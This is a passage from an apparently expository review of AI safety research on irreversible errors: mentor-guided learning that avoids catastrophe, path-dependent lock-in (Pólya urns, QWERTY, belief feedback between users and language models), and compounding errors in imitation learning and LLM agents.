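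The chance of breaking this guarantee is at most (1 − β)/w, where β is the agent's degree of pessimism and w is the probability it initially gave to the world where the event is ruinous. When w is small, β must therefore be very close to 1. For example, if w is one in a billion, a 99 percent guarantee needs β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with more accurate beliefs. Nobody can compute the agent's decisions unless the range of possible worlds is very simple. Cohen and Hutter also prove only that the agent's performance eventually matches the mentor's, without saying how soon. They compare the two starting from the agent's current situation, so a trap the agent has already entered does not count against it.

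### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The agent does not compute beliefs about whole worlds. Its payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to loss of control over AI. Multiplying the payoffs gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, even if the risks at different steps are not independent. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

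Small risks add up quickly under this objective. For example, an agent might run an average risk of one in a million at each step.

| Steps | Sum of the risks | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10⁵ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁷ | 10 | 99.995% |

If each step carries a 10⁻⁶ risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. The 63 percent chance of catastrophe is lower than the sum of the per-step risks because a catastrophe can ruin the run only once. The harm is therefore subadditive, and the problem is that the agent's risk budget is too large. Keeping the chance of catastrophe below one percent over a million steps would require an average risk of about 10⁻⁸ per step.

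Christiano's accounting correctly reflects the danger in this case. One-step loss is an expected loss, so if each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything, ρ is 10⁻⁶. Over a million steps, the ceiling ρT is 1, which is above the 0.63 probability of catastrophe, as it should be. But ρ is hard to measure. To conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per step is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million steps without a catastrophe. To conclude that it is below 10⁻⁸, the developer needs about 300 million.

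Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. If the total excess risk over a run of T steps grows as √T, catastrophe is practically certain in a long run, even if the average risk per step becomes very small. Plaut and colleagues therefore want subconstant regret, meaning that the total approaches zero as T grows. They define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's. In the million-step example, with a mentor who runs no risk, regret is about 1. If the mentor is optimal, regret cannot fall during a run, since each step can only add to it. But an agent facing a longer run can be stricter from the start and so end with lower total regret.

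### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, even with a mentor who is always safe, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor about a fixed share of its inputs or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs never change.

The proof divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, and the agent can't use the safe action in one section to work out the safe action in another. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it errs about 450,000 times. If a wrong action carries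 an average risk of 1 in 40,000 (the most the proof allows when risk changes by at most 1 across the whole range), the risks add up to about 11. The agent's chance of survival is then roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

The number of sections has to be chosen carefully, because a wrong action becomes less risky as the sections get narrower. With a million sections, an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61 percent chance of surviving. The proof works because the number of sections can always be set much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than the number of steps.

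### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

The construction needs a mentor whose choices follow no learnable pattern. If they do follow one, Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm that works:

1. Before the run, the agent replaces all the policies the mentor might be following with a finite set that approximates them, and gives each the same weight.
2. At each step, with a small probability, it asks the mentor what to do. It lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently and selects one that did best.
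3. When it does not ask, it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. It looks up the action this policy recommends and finds the most similar stored input for which the mentor took that action. If even that input is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
5. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of Hedge, a standard online learning method, and they limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The similarity check limits the harm each departure can do, because the agent only takes actions that the mentor took in a similar case.

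For example, suppose a single number describes each input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds allow about 100 mistakes in a million steps, each adding a risk of about 10⁻⁴, for a total of 0.01. In a billion steps they allow about 1,000 mistakes, but each adds only about 10⁻⁶, so the total is 0.001. The total risk falls because the agent requires closer matches in longer runs. As in Christiano's argument, the calculation multiplies the number of errors by the most harm one error can do, but here the agent reduces that maximum by asking. The share of steps on which it asks also falls, from about 10 percent to about 3 percent.

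The guarantee has two main conditions. The first is that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class. If an adversary picks the inputs, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner even if the learner sees every correct answer. Even very simple classes can fail this test. For example, if a doctor ignores every spot on an X-ray below some exact size and treats the rest, an adversary can keep showing spots between the largest size she is known to ignore and the smallest she is known to treat, and the learner can keep guessing wrong forever. If the inputs are random enough that the adversary cannot concentrate them too tightly, the class only needs a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. The doctor's class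 meets this weaker condition because its VC dimension is 1.

The second condition, local generalization, limits the loss when the agent takes an action that the mentor chose for a different input. The agent's payoff can be lower than the right action's payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, if the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot in the same place should be nearly as safe.

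Plaut and colleagues prove matching positive and negative results when payoffs are added instead of multiplied. The sum can represent the total amount of irreversible damage, rather than the chance of a single catastrophe. The results match because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and −ln(1 − r) is almost exactly r when the risk r is small. Sums can therefore still be used when there are traps, provided the sum itself, and not just the average, approaches zero.

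### Earning rewards in a world with traps

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, so in their later paper, on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues also require high reward. They start the mentor and the agent in the same state and compare the total reward each earns on its own path. By this measure, an agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

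The result rests on three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first takes any algorithm that learns well when it sees the right answer at every step, and has it ask on a random fraction of steps and learn only from those. The second adds the similarity check, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

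This last reduction is surprising, since an agent can easily avoid disaster in a particular environment without doing anything worthwhile. But the agent never sees its payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent how likely the agent is to reach various states, which turns a bound on catastrophe into a bound on how far the agent strays from the mentor's path.

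The last step of the proof is to split regret into two parts. State-based regret is the reward lost because the agent ends up in worse states than the mentor, assuming the mentor's actions in both sets of states. Action-based regret is the reward lost because the agent acts worse than the mentor would in the agent's states. For the agent in Hell, state-based regret is T − 1 and action-based regret is zero. Theorists who measure regret on the agent's own states count only the action-based part.

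If the total regret for avoiding catastrophe is δ, action-based regret is at most δ, but state-based regret can be as high as δT, because one mistake may affect the rewards of all remaining steps. With δ = 0.01 and a million steps, the agent may lose up to about 10,000 units of reward, or one percent of the maximum. If δ stayed constant as T grew, the possible loss per step would not shrink, so the agent needs subconstant regret for catastrophe to get sublinear regret for reward.

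The bounds get much worse as n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, increases. Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows what these bounds allow.

| Dimensions (n) | Bound as a share of 10⁶ steps | Steps until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
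| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

With ten dimensions, a million agents that each act once a second would need about 300 million years to bring the share down to ten percent, because the agent has to cover the space of possible states with stored answers, and the number it needs multiplies with every added dimension. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for learners that could recover from every mistake, so irreversibility is not the cause. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start, so that it does not have to learn everything from questions. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because computing the finite set of policies takes too long.

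### How good the mentor has to be

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If a mentor runs a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per step, an agent that matches her perfectly still has a 63 percent chance of causing one in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if no such mentor exists. This rule is reasonable for surgery or driving, where experts have long track records, but it is harder to apply to tasks no one has done before, because nobody can say how safe a mentor's choices would be.

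The mentor also has to be available, because the agent has to wait for each answer. In the one-dimensional example, the agent asks about 100,000 questions in its first million steps. At a minute each, answering them would take one person about ten months of full-time work. In Christiano's setting, people correct mistakes by retraining k steps later. That is too late for a trap, so in unfamiliar cases the mentor has to answer before the agent acts.

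It also matters that the mentor says what she would do herself, whereas in many oversight schemes a person watches the agent and steps in when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person watching may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that she would never stumble into it herself. Her demonstrations can therefore be safe even if she can't reliably judge an agent's plans.

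### What counts as a similar case

Local generalization fails if danger begins abruptly, for example if the risk of cancer jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description would place spots just above and below that size far apart, because they are not really similar. The agent only needs to measure how far a new case is from the closest stored one, without having this description or knowing L. They also show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which no algorithm can do in general, even with a learnable mentor and random inputs.

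The reply is correct, but somebody still has to supply a measure of distance that separates safe cases from dangerous ones, and that is most of the difficulty. Suppose the mentor is asked about one of the two copies of the customer records and deletes it to save space. Later the agent finds the other folder, which has the same name, size and contents, and deletes it as well. The two cases are identical by any measure based only on the folder, but the second deletion removes the only remaining copy. A safe measure has to account for everything that affects whether an action can be undone, including what the agent has already done.

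Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm relies on measuring these distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. They also assume the agent can observe the full state, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that cannot see whether a duplicate still exists.

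## Lock-in through self-reinforcement

Early errors can also lock in a long-run outcome even when no single step is irreversible. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

The expected final share of red balls always equals the current share. The share starts at 1/2, and the first draw moves it to 2/3 or 1/3, so the color of that ball makes a difference of 1/3 to the expected final share. The hundredth draw leaves 102 balls in the urn, so its color makes a difference of only 1/102. The share eventually settles, and it is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 1, but the early draws largely determine where.

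Suppose an AI system sets up record-keeping for new clinics, using one of two formats, and the worse format is called red. The system normally copies the format of a random existing clinic, but when it errs it always picks red. Over T = 10,000 clinics, a regret bound of √T allows 100 errors. The table shows how much the timing of those errors matters.

| When the 100 errors happen | Expected final share of red |
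|---|---|
| In the first 100 steps | 99% |
| Spread evenly over the run | 52.5% |
| In the last 100 steps | 50.5% |

In the first row, the urn holds 101 red balls and one blue ball after 100 steps. A hundred blue draws in a row would restore the balance, so the system has not entered a trap, but the chance of such a run is less than 1 in 10⁵⁹.

The regret bound limits the number of errors but not when they happen. Learners also tend to make most of their errors early, when they have learned little and each error matters most. A system that has made √t errors after t steps was wrong ten percent of the time in its first 100 steps, but only about 0.5 percent of the time around step 10,000.

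One-step loss still measures each error correctly. An error at the first step raises the expected share from 1/2 to 2/3, so its loss is 1/6, which is also the value of ρ. A developer who measured the loss around step 10,000 would find about 1/20,000, which underestimates the first-step loss by a factor of more than 3,000. She could let the system make its early mistakes in a test environment where nobody copies them, but each new use of the system may start a new urn.

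### Competing technologies

In the basic urn both colors usually survive, but stronger reinforcement can eliminate one of them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently adopts technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person weighs this preference against the number of earlier adopters of each technology. Once A is far enough ahead, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, which increases its lead.

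Suppose a natural preference is worth as much as 9.5 earlier adopters. Until one technology leads by 10, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. If A leads by x, its chance of taking over the market is (x + 10)/20, so each adoption changes that chance by five percentage points. On average, it takes 100 adoptions for one technology to win. After that, no single choice matters. An overseer who first studied the market then would correctly find each choice harmless, but would miss the earlier period when choices mattered.

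*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of this work, compares increasing returns with constant and diminishing returns. With constant or diminishing returns, the technologies end up with equal shares, whatever order adopters arrive in. With increasing returns, the order decides which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one.

Lock-in can happen even without chance. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, option A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and option B is worth 8 plus 0.2 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next person. B would be worth 28 if those 100 people had chosen it, but because nobody has, it is worth only 8. A subsidy of just over 2 would have been enough to make people choose B at the start, but now it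 would have to exceed 12.

Lock-in is not inevitable in these models. Arthur notes that if the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) recounts how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error to make the typebars jam less often. By the start of the 1880s, Americans owned perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Other manufacturers then built machines without typebars, which removed the original reason for the layout. Some of them sold a keyboard whose home-row letters could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

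David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used QWERTY from the start. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had those machines. Manufacturers switched to QWERTY because changing their keyboards was much cheaper than retraining typists.

David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak had helped design. In those experiments, the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. David cautioned that his story did not establish how common such outcomes are.

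In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better than QWERTY. *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) argues that although it is hard to deny that the past influences the future, it takes much more evidence to show that the past has locked people into choices that no longer suit them.

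Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) used probability theory and electronic search experiments to defend David and Arthur. On the other side, Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of market participants staying with an inferior product over time.

Both sides may be partly right. Suppose that Dvorak is five percent faster and that retraining takes 100 hours. Someone who types for an hour a day would save about three minutes a day, so they would need almost six years to recover the time spent retraining. A beginner, who has to learn some layout anyway, would benefit immediately. QWERTY could then survive because of its history while slowing each user only slightly.

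### Beliefs that pass between users and models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs. Developers train models on what people write, people adopt some beliefs from the models' output, and developers train the next models on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this loop reduces the diversity of beliefs and may entrench false ones.

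The formal model has one AI system and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each user takes a noisy measurement and combines all of their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the users' estimates. More confident estimates get more weight, but the AI discounts each user's confidence by multiplying it by λ₁, and users discount the AI's by multiplying it by λ₂.

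Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own measurements, so they count those measurements twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them, and they count the same evidence again.

Whether this causes lock-in depends on how much confidence remains after a round trip from a user to the AI and back to the users. One unit of confidence from a user reaches the AI as λ₁ units. Each of the N − 1 users then receives λ₁λ₂ units, for a total of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this total is below 1, the echo fades and the group approaches the truth. At 0.9, a measurement and all its echoes together never count for more than ten times the original. At 1.1, the echo of an early measurement is almost 14,000 times as strong as the original after 100 round trips. The echoes grow exponentially and outweigh new measurements, so the group's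 estimate freezes. With 100 users, λ₁ and λ₂ only have to be slightly above 0.1 for this to happen.

(The theorem as printed concerns each user's private average, which approaches the truth in any case. The proof is about the combined estimates.)

The theorem shows only that the frozen estimate is almost certainly not exactly right. If 100 users make independent errors, their frozen estimate will still usually be much closer to the truth than a single user's measurement. The freeze does more damage if the true value later changes, because the group will hardly respond to new measurements.

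The low threshold also assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averages instead, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the total is λ₂, and lock-in happens only if users trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. They also leave open how far fact-checking and other independent sources of information would counteract the loop.

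They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum, and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary, and the people revised their opinions according to how much they trusted it. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. The group converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, and the average opinion on it moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

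This differs from the formal model, in which the group settles on a weighted average of its measurements and does not tend to move to an extreme. The same small language model played every person in the simulation, so its own biases may explain some of the movement. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to also give people new evidence, since lock-in requires that beliefs persist despite such evidence.

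### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for a loss of diversity in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts close together. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. Larger branches mean more diverse conversations. Their main analysis covered only concepts in users' messages that related to morality, politics or religion.

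On this measure, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. It did at all three switches they could study, but for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, some other measures showed no clear change and one suggested a slight upward turn.

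A further analysis followed individual users among the most active one percent and controlled for time, language and other factors. The table gives the estimated change in a user's diversity after each update, divided by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation so that the measures are comparable.

| Measure of diversity | Change per update (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
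| Tree measure, moral, political and religious concepts (main measure) | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Tree measure, all conversations | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Tree measure, without repeated template messages | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree | −0.001 | 0.98 |
| Spread across topics | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations | −0.14 | 0.030 |

All six estimates are negative but small, and only two meet the usual standard of p < 0.05. None meets the stricter threshold of about 0.008 that a strict correction for six tests would require. That correction is probably too severe, because the measures overlap.

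Even a clear drop in diversity after an update would not show that the loop caused it. The method assumes that everything else affecting diversity changes smoothly around the update. But a new version can differ in style, abilities and refusals, and any of these could change what people write to it, even if the model had learned nothing from its users' beliefs. People may also discuss fewer topics with a chatbot without holding fewer opinions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occur.

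Research on recommender systems, which they consider the closest parallel, is also mixed. Some randomized trials found that recommendations create echo chambers, but other studies found the opposite, and systematic reviews have not settled the question.

### Harmful lock-in and ordinary convergence

Diversity of opinion also falls when people learn something. For example, it does no harm when a population comes to agree that the earth orbits the sun. A loss of diversity therefore counts as a sign of harm only when combined with other evidence.

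One test for path dependence is whether a different early history would have led to the same result. If many groups start with different opinions, see the same evidence and end up agreeing, the evidence probably explains their agreement. The process is path-dependent if each group instead ends up wherever its first few members happened to lean.

Path dependence can still be harmless. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. One side becomes standard by chance and is then very hard to change, but either side would do. Lock-in is harmful only if a better alternative exists and the benefits of moving to it exceed the costs. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes how people can remain stuck even then, because nobody gains by switching alone, even though everyone would be better off with the new technology.

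A good choice can also become harmful later. Arthur mentions the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways, which people adopted for sound engineering reasons and then found hard to abandon when conditions changed. An audit at the time of adoption would have found nothing wrong with either choice.

Suppose a developer keeps testing modified versions of an AI system on the same questions and replaces the current version only when another scores higher. The current version probably won partly by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that later versions then have to beat an inflated score. For example, if the current version can answer 70 percent of such questions but happened to score 74 percent on the test, a version that can answer 72 percent will probably lose unless it also gets lucky. The paper presents this as a possible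 mechanism and does not isolate its effect.

The developer can check for this kind of lock-in by testing both versions on new questions. The equivalent test for beliefs is to see how people respond to new evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest a randomized experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could run the experiment for several months and then show every participant the same strong evidence against a widely shared belief. If those who had received the unaltered answers changed their minds less than the others, this would be more direct evidence of lock-in than a fall in diversity is.

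## Errors that cause further errors

A mistake can put a system in situations where it is more likely to make another. The clearest theory of this comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the regret of such a system can grow with the square of the task's length.

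Suppose a developer records an expert driver and trains a system to predict what the driver does in each situation. In situations like those in the recordings, the system picks a wrong action with probability ε. But the expert never drifts toward the edge of the road, so the recordings do not show how to get back from there. After its first error, the system is in a situation its training did not cover, and it may err at every later step.

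In the worst case, the system never returns to the right course after an error. An error at the first step then spoils the whole run, and an error halfway through spoils half of it. If errors are rare and occur at a rate of ε per step, a run of T steps has about εT errors. Each spoils T/2 steps on average, for a total of about εT²/2 bad steps. Ross and Bagnell's upper limit is εT². The table shows the numbers for ε = 0.001.

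| Steps (T) | Bad steps if errors are independent | Bad steps if the system never returns | Upper limit (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

The growth is quadratic only while most runs contain no error. In longer runs, nearly every step is bad, and the bound exceeds the number of steps.

### Recoverability and the stakes bound

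The effect of such an error on the stakes bound, ρ, depends on whether the expert could recover from it. If the car is in a ditch, nobody can drive it out, so the error has led into a trap and its one-step loss includes the losses over the rest of the run. If the car is only near the edge of the road, the expert could steer back within a step or two, so the one-step loss is small. Each further bad step is then a separate error by a system that does not know how to steer back.

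In the second case, total harm is still at most ρ times the number of wrong actions. The developer measured an error rate of 0.1 percent on the expert's situations, but over 100 steps the system errs 4.9 percent of the time. Her estimate of the harm is therefore too low by a factor of about 49, even if her value for ρ is correct.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, separate these two quantities. They define a constant u as the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately after it. This is ρ with the expert in place of the aligned system. Using the same telescoping sum as Christiano, they prove that the system's total extra cost is at most uεT, provided that ε is the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into. uεT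 has the same form as the residual term ρε′T in Buhl and colleagues' bound.

In the worst case u is as large as T, but it stays small if the expert can recover quickly. For example, if a mistake causes a loss of 1 at first and that loss shrinks by ten percent at every step after the expert takes over, u is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, however long the run is.

To lower the error rate in the system's own situations, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

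1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first system on the recordings.
2. The system performs the task, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new system on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the version that does best in a final test.

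The analysis treats each round as one step of online learning. If regret over the rounds is low, at least one version has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

Continual retraining in a low-stakes setting works in much the same way, but an error can keep causing others until the next retraining. Suppose an agent acts once a second and is retrained once a day. If it goes off course with probability 0.001 per step and cannot return before the retraining, it will be off course for almost 99 percent of the day on average. The expert's answers in DAgger also come too late to keep the agent out of a state it cannot leave.

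### Learning from demonstrations alone

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying an expert without further feedback often does much better on long tasks than the quadratic result suggested. They study systems that learn by log loss, which penalizes a system more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text.

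Suppose the developer has n demonstrations of T steps each, and each step carries a reward between 0 and 1. The older analysis limits the regret to about T²/n, and Foster and colleagues reduce this to about T/n. With 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, the limit falls from 10 to 0.1, ignoring constants and a term for the number of possible policies.

Ross and Bagnell's result still holds, because it takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the system departs from the expert anywhere in a run, which falls as 1/n regardless of the run's length. The system has more opportunities to depart in a longer run, but it also has more to learn from in a longer demonstration. The error rate per step therefore falls roughly as 1/(nT), and multiplying it by the T² in Ross and Bagnell's bound gives T/n.

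The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the system can copy her exactly, and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², unless her choices are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues found that regret did not increase with task length in simulated walking and an Atari game, after they scaled rewards to make different lengths comparable. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear.

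The second condition matters most for AI oversight. If a system cannot copy the expert exactly, more demonstrations will not bring its error rate to zero. Foster and colleagues expect that copying is often unstable in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

### A branching model of errors

A more general model allows for errors that do not ruin everything that follows. It assumes each error causes R further errors on average. Each of those causes R more, so one original error leads to 1 + R + R² + … errors, including itself. If R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − R). The last column of the table counts only the original error and the first 50 rounds of errors it causes.

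| Further errors per error (R) | Total per original error | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.95 |
| 1 | no limit | 51 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 1,281 |

Qiu and colleagues' model had the same threshold, with beliefs freezing once a unit of confidence returned through the feedback loop as more than one unit. Near the threshold, small changes in R have a large effect on the total number of errors. If a reviewer catches one error in five before it can cause others, R falls from 1.1 to 0.88, and the total per original error is about 8.

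Totals vary widely around the average. For example, suppose an error causes two more with probability 0.45 and otherwise none, so that R is 0.9. The average total is 10, but 55 percent of original errors cause nothing further. Most of the total comes from a few large cascades, which a short trial may well miss.

The branching model leaves one-step loss unchanged, since each later error has a one-step loss of its own. A developer who knows ρ but counts only original errors will underestimate the harm by a factor of 1/(1 − R). In principle she could avoid this by measuring the error rate over whole runs in realistic conditions, but if R is close to 1, even long runs may have very different error rates.

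### Language models that read their own errors

A language model generates text by continuing the text in its context, which includes its own earlier answers. If those answers contain errors, a likely continuation may contain more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

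A model with a constant 99 percent chance of getting each step right would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, this rises to 693 steps. Most of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best in their first experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50 percent chance of a flawless run within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward does not fully explain the decline.

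To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost always right, so the length of the text had little effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Larger models coped better with length than smaller ones but were just as susceptible to earlier errors. Because the researchers set the error rate, this is good evidence that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

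Qwen3 models with thinking switched on write out their reasoning before they answer, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make models aim for success instead of a plausible continuation, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Removing old turns also helped models without thinking, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

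The task is artificial, and in real work an agent has to build on what it has already done, so it cannot start each step afresh. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* suggests that careful design can keep even long chains reliable. This 2026 paper describes computing MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls, and presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a chain of that length would have only a 14 percent chance of finishing without an error. The method stored intermediate results outside the model and made the arithmetic reliable by comparing repeated attempts. Such comparison works when a step has a single answer that the attempts can agree on.

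### How often agents recover

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents on software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. They had labels for every step in the first two kinds of task. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4 and 58.1 percent.

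These increases are more than tenfold, but they imply a much smaller increase in the total number of errors. If only the previous step matters, a wrong step adds 0.37 expected errors at the next step in software engineering and 0.53 in computer use. Using these values as R in the branching model gives totals of 1.6 and 2.1 errors per original error. Over a long run, about 4.8 percent of software engineering steps and 11.2 percent of computer use steps would be wrong.

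Another of their measurements suggests a somewhat higher R. They used two language models to classify each mistake as new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. In the branching model this share eventually settles at 1 − R, so 39 percent corresponds to an R of about 0.6 and a total of about 2.6. The two language models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new.

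Neither estimate proves that one error caused another. Hard tasks produce more errors throughout, so wrong steps would cluster even if none influenced the next. R also probably varies between tasks. *World Model Science* (2026) reports that error cascades in agents stayed bounded, but that the largest grew from a size of 7 to 490 as tasks became longer. Some growth is expected, since a longer run has room for larger cascades, but it means short tests can underestimate how large cascades can get.

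Agents can fail often even when R is modest, because the task may depend on the step that went wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of runs. The rate was 72 percent in software engineering, where failing tests and error messages expose mistakes, and 19 percent in computer use, where agents noticed their mistakes more often but got less help in fixing them. In 84.1 percent of failed runs on these two kinds of task, the last step looked correct.

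Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents using computers and websites recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors. The rate was about 55 percent on general computer tasks but only 33 percent on web tasks, which a different agent performed. This count is more favorable than Rahman and colleagues' partly because an agent can fix an error and still fail the task for other reasons. Duan and colleagues also report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type, so an earlier mistake in the context can be useful if the agent has seen how to correct it.

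### Errors that stay in the world

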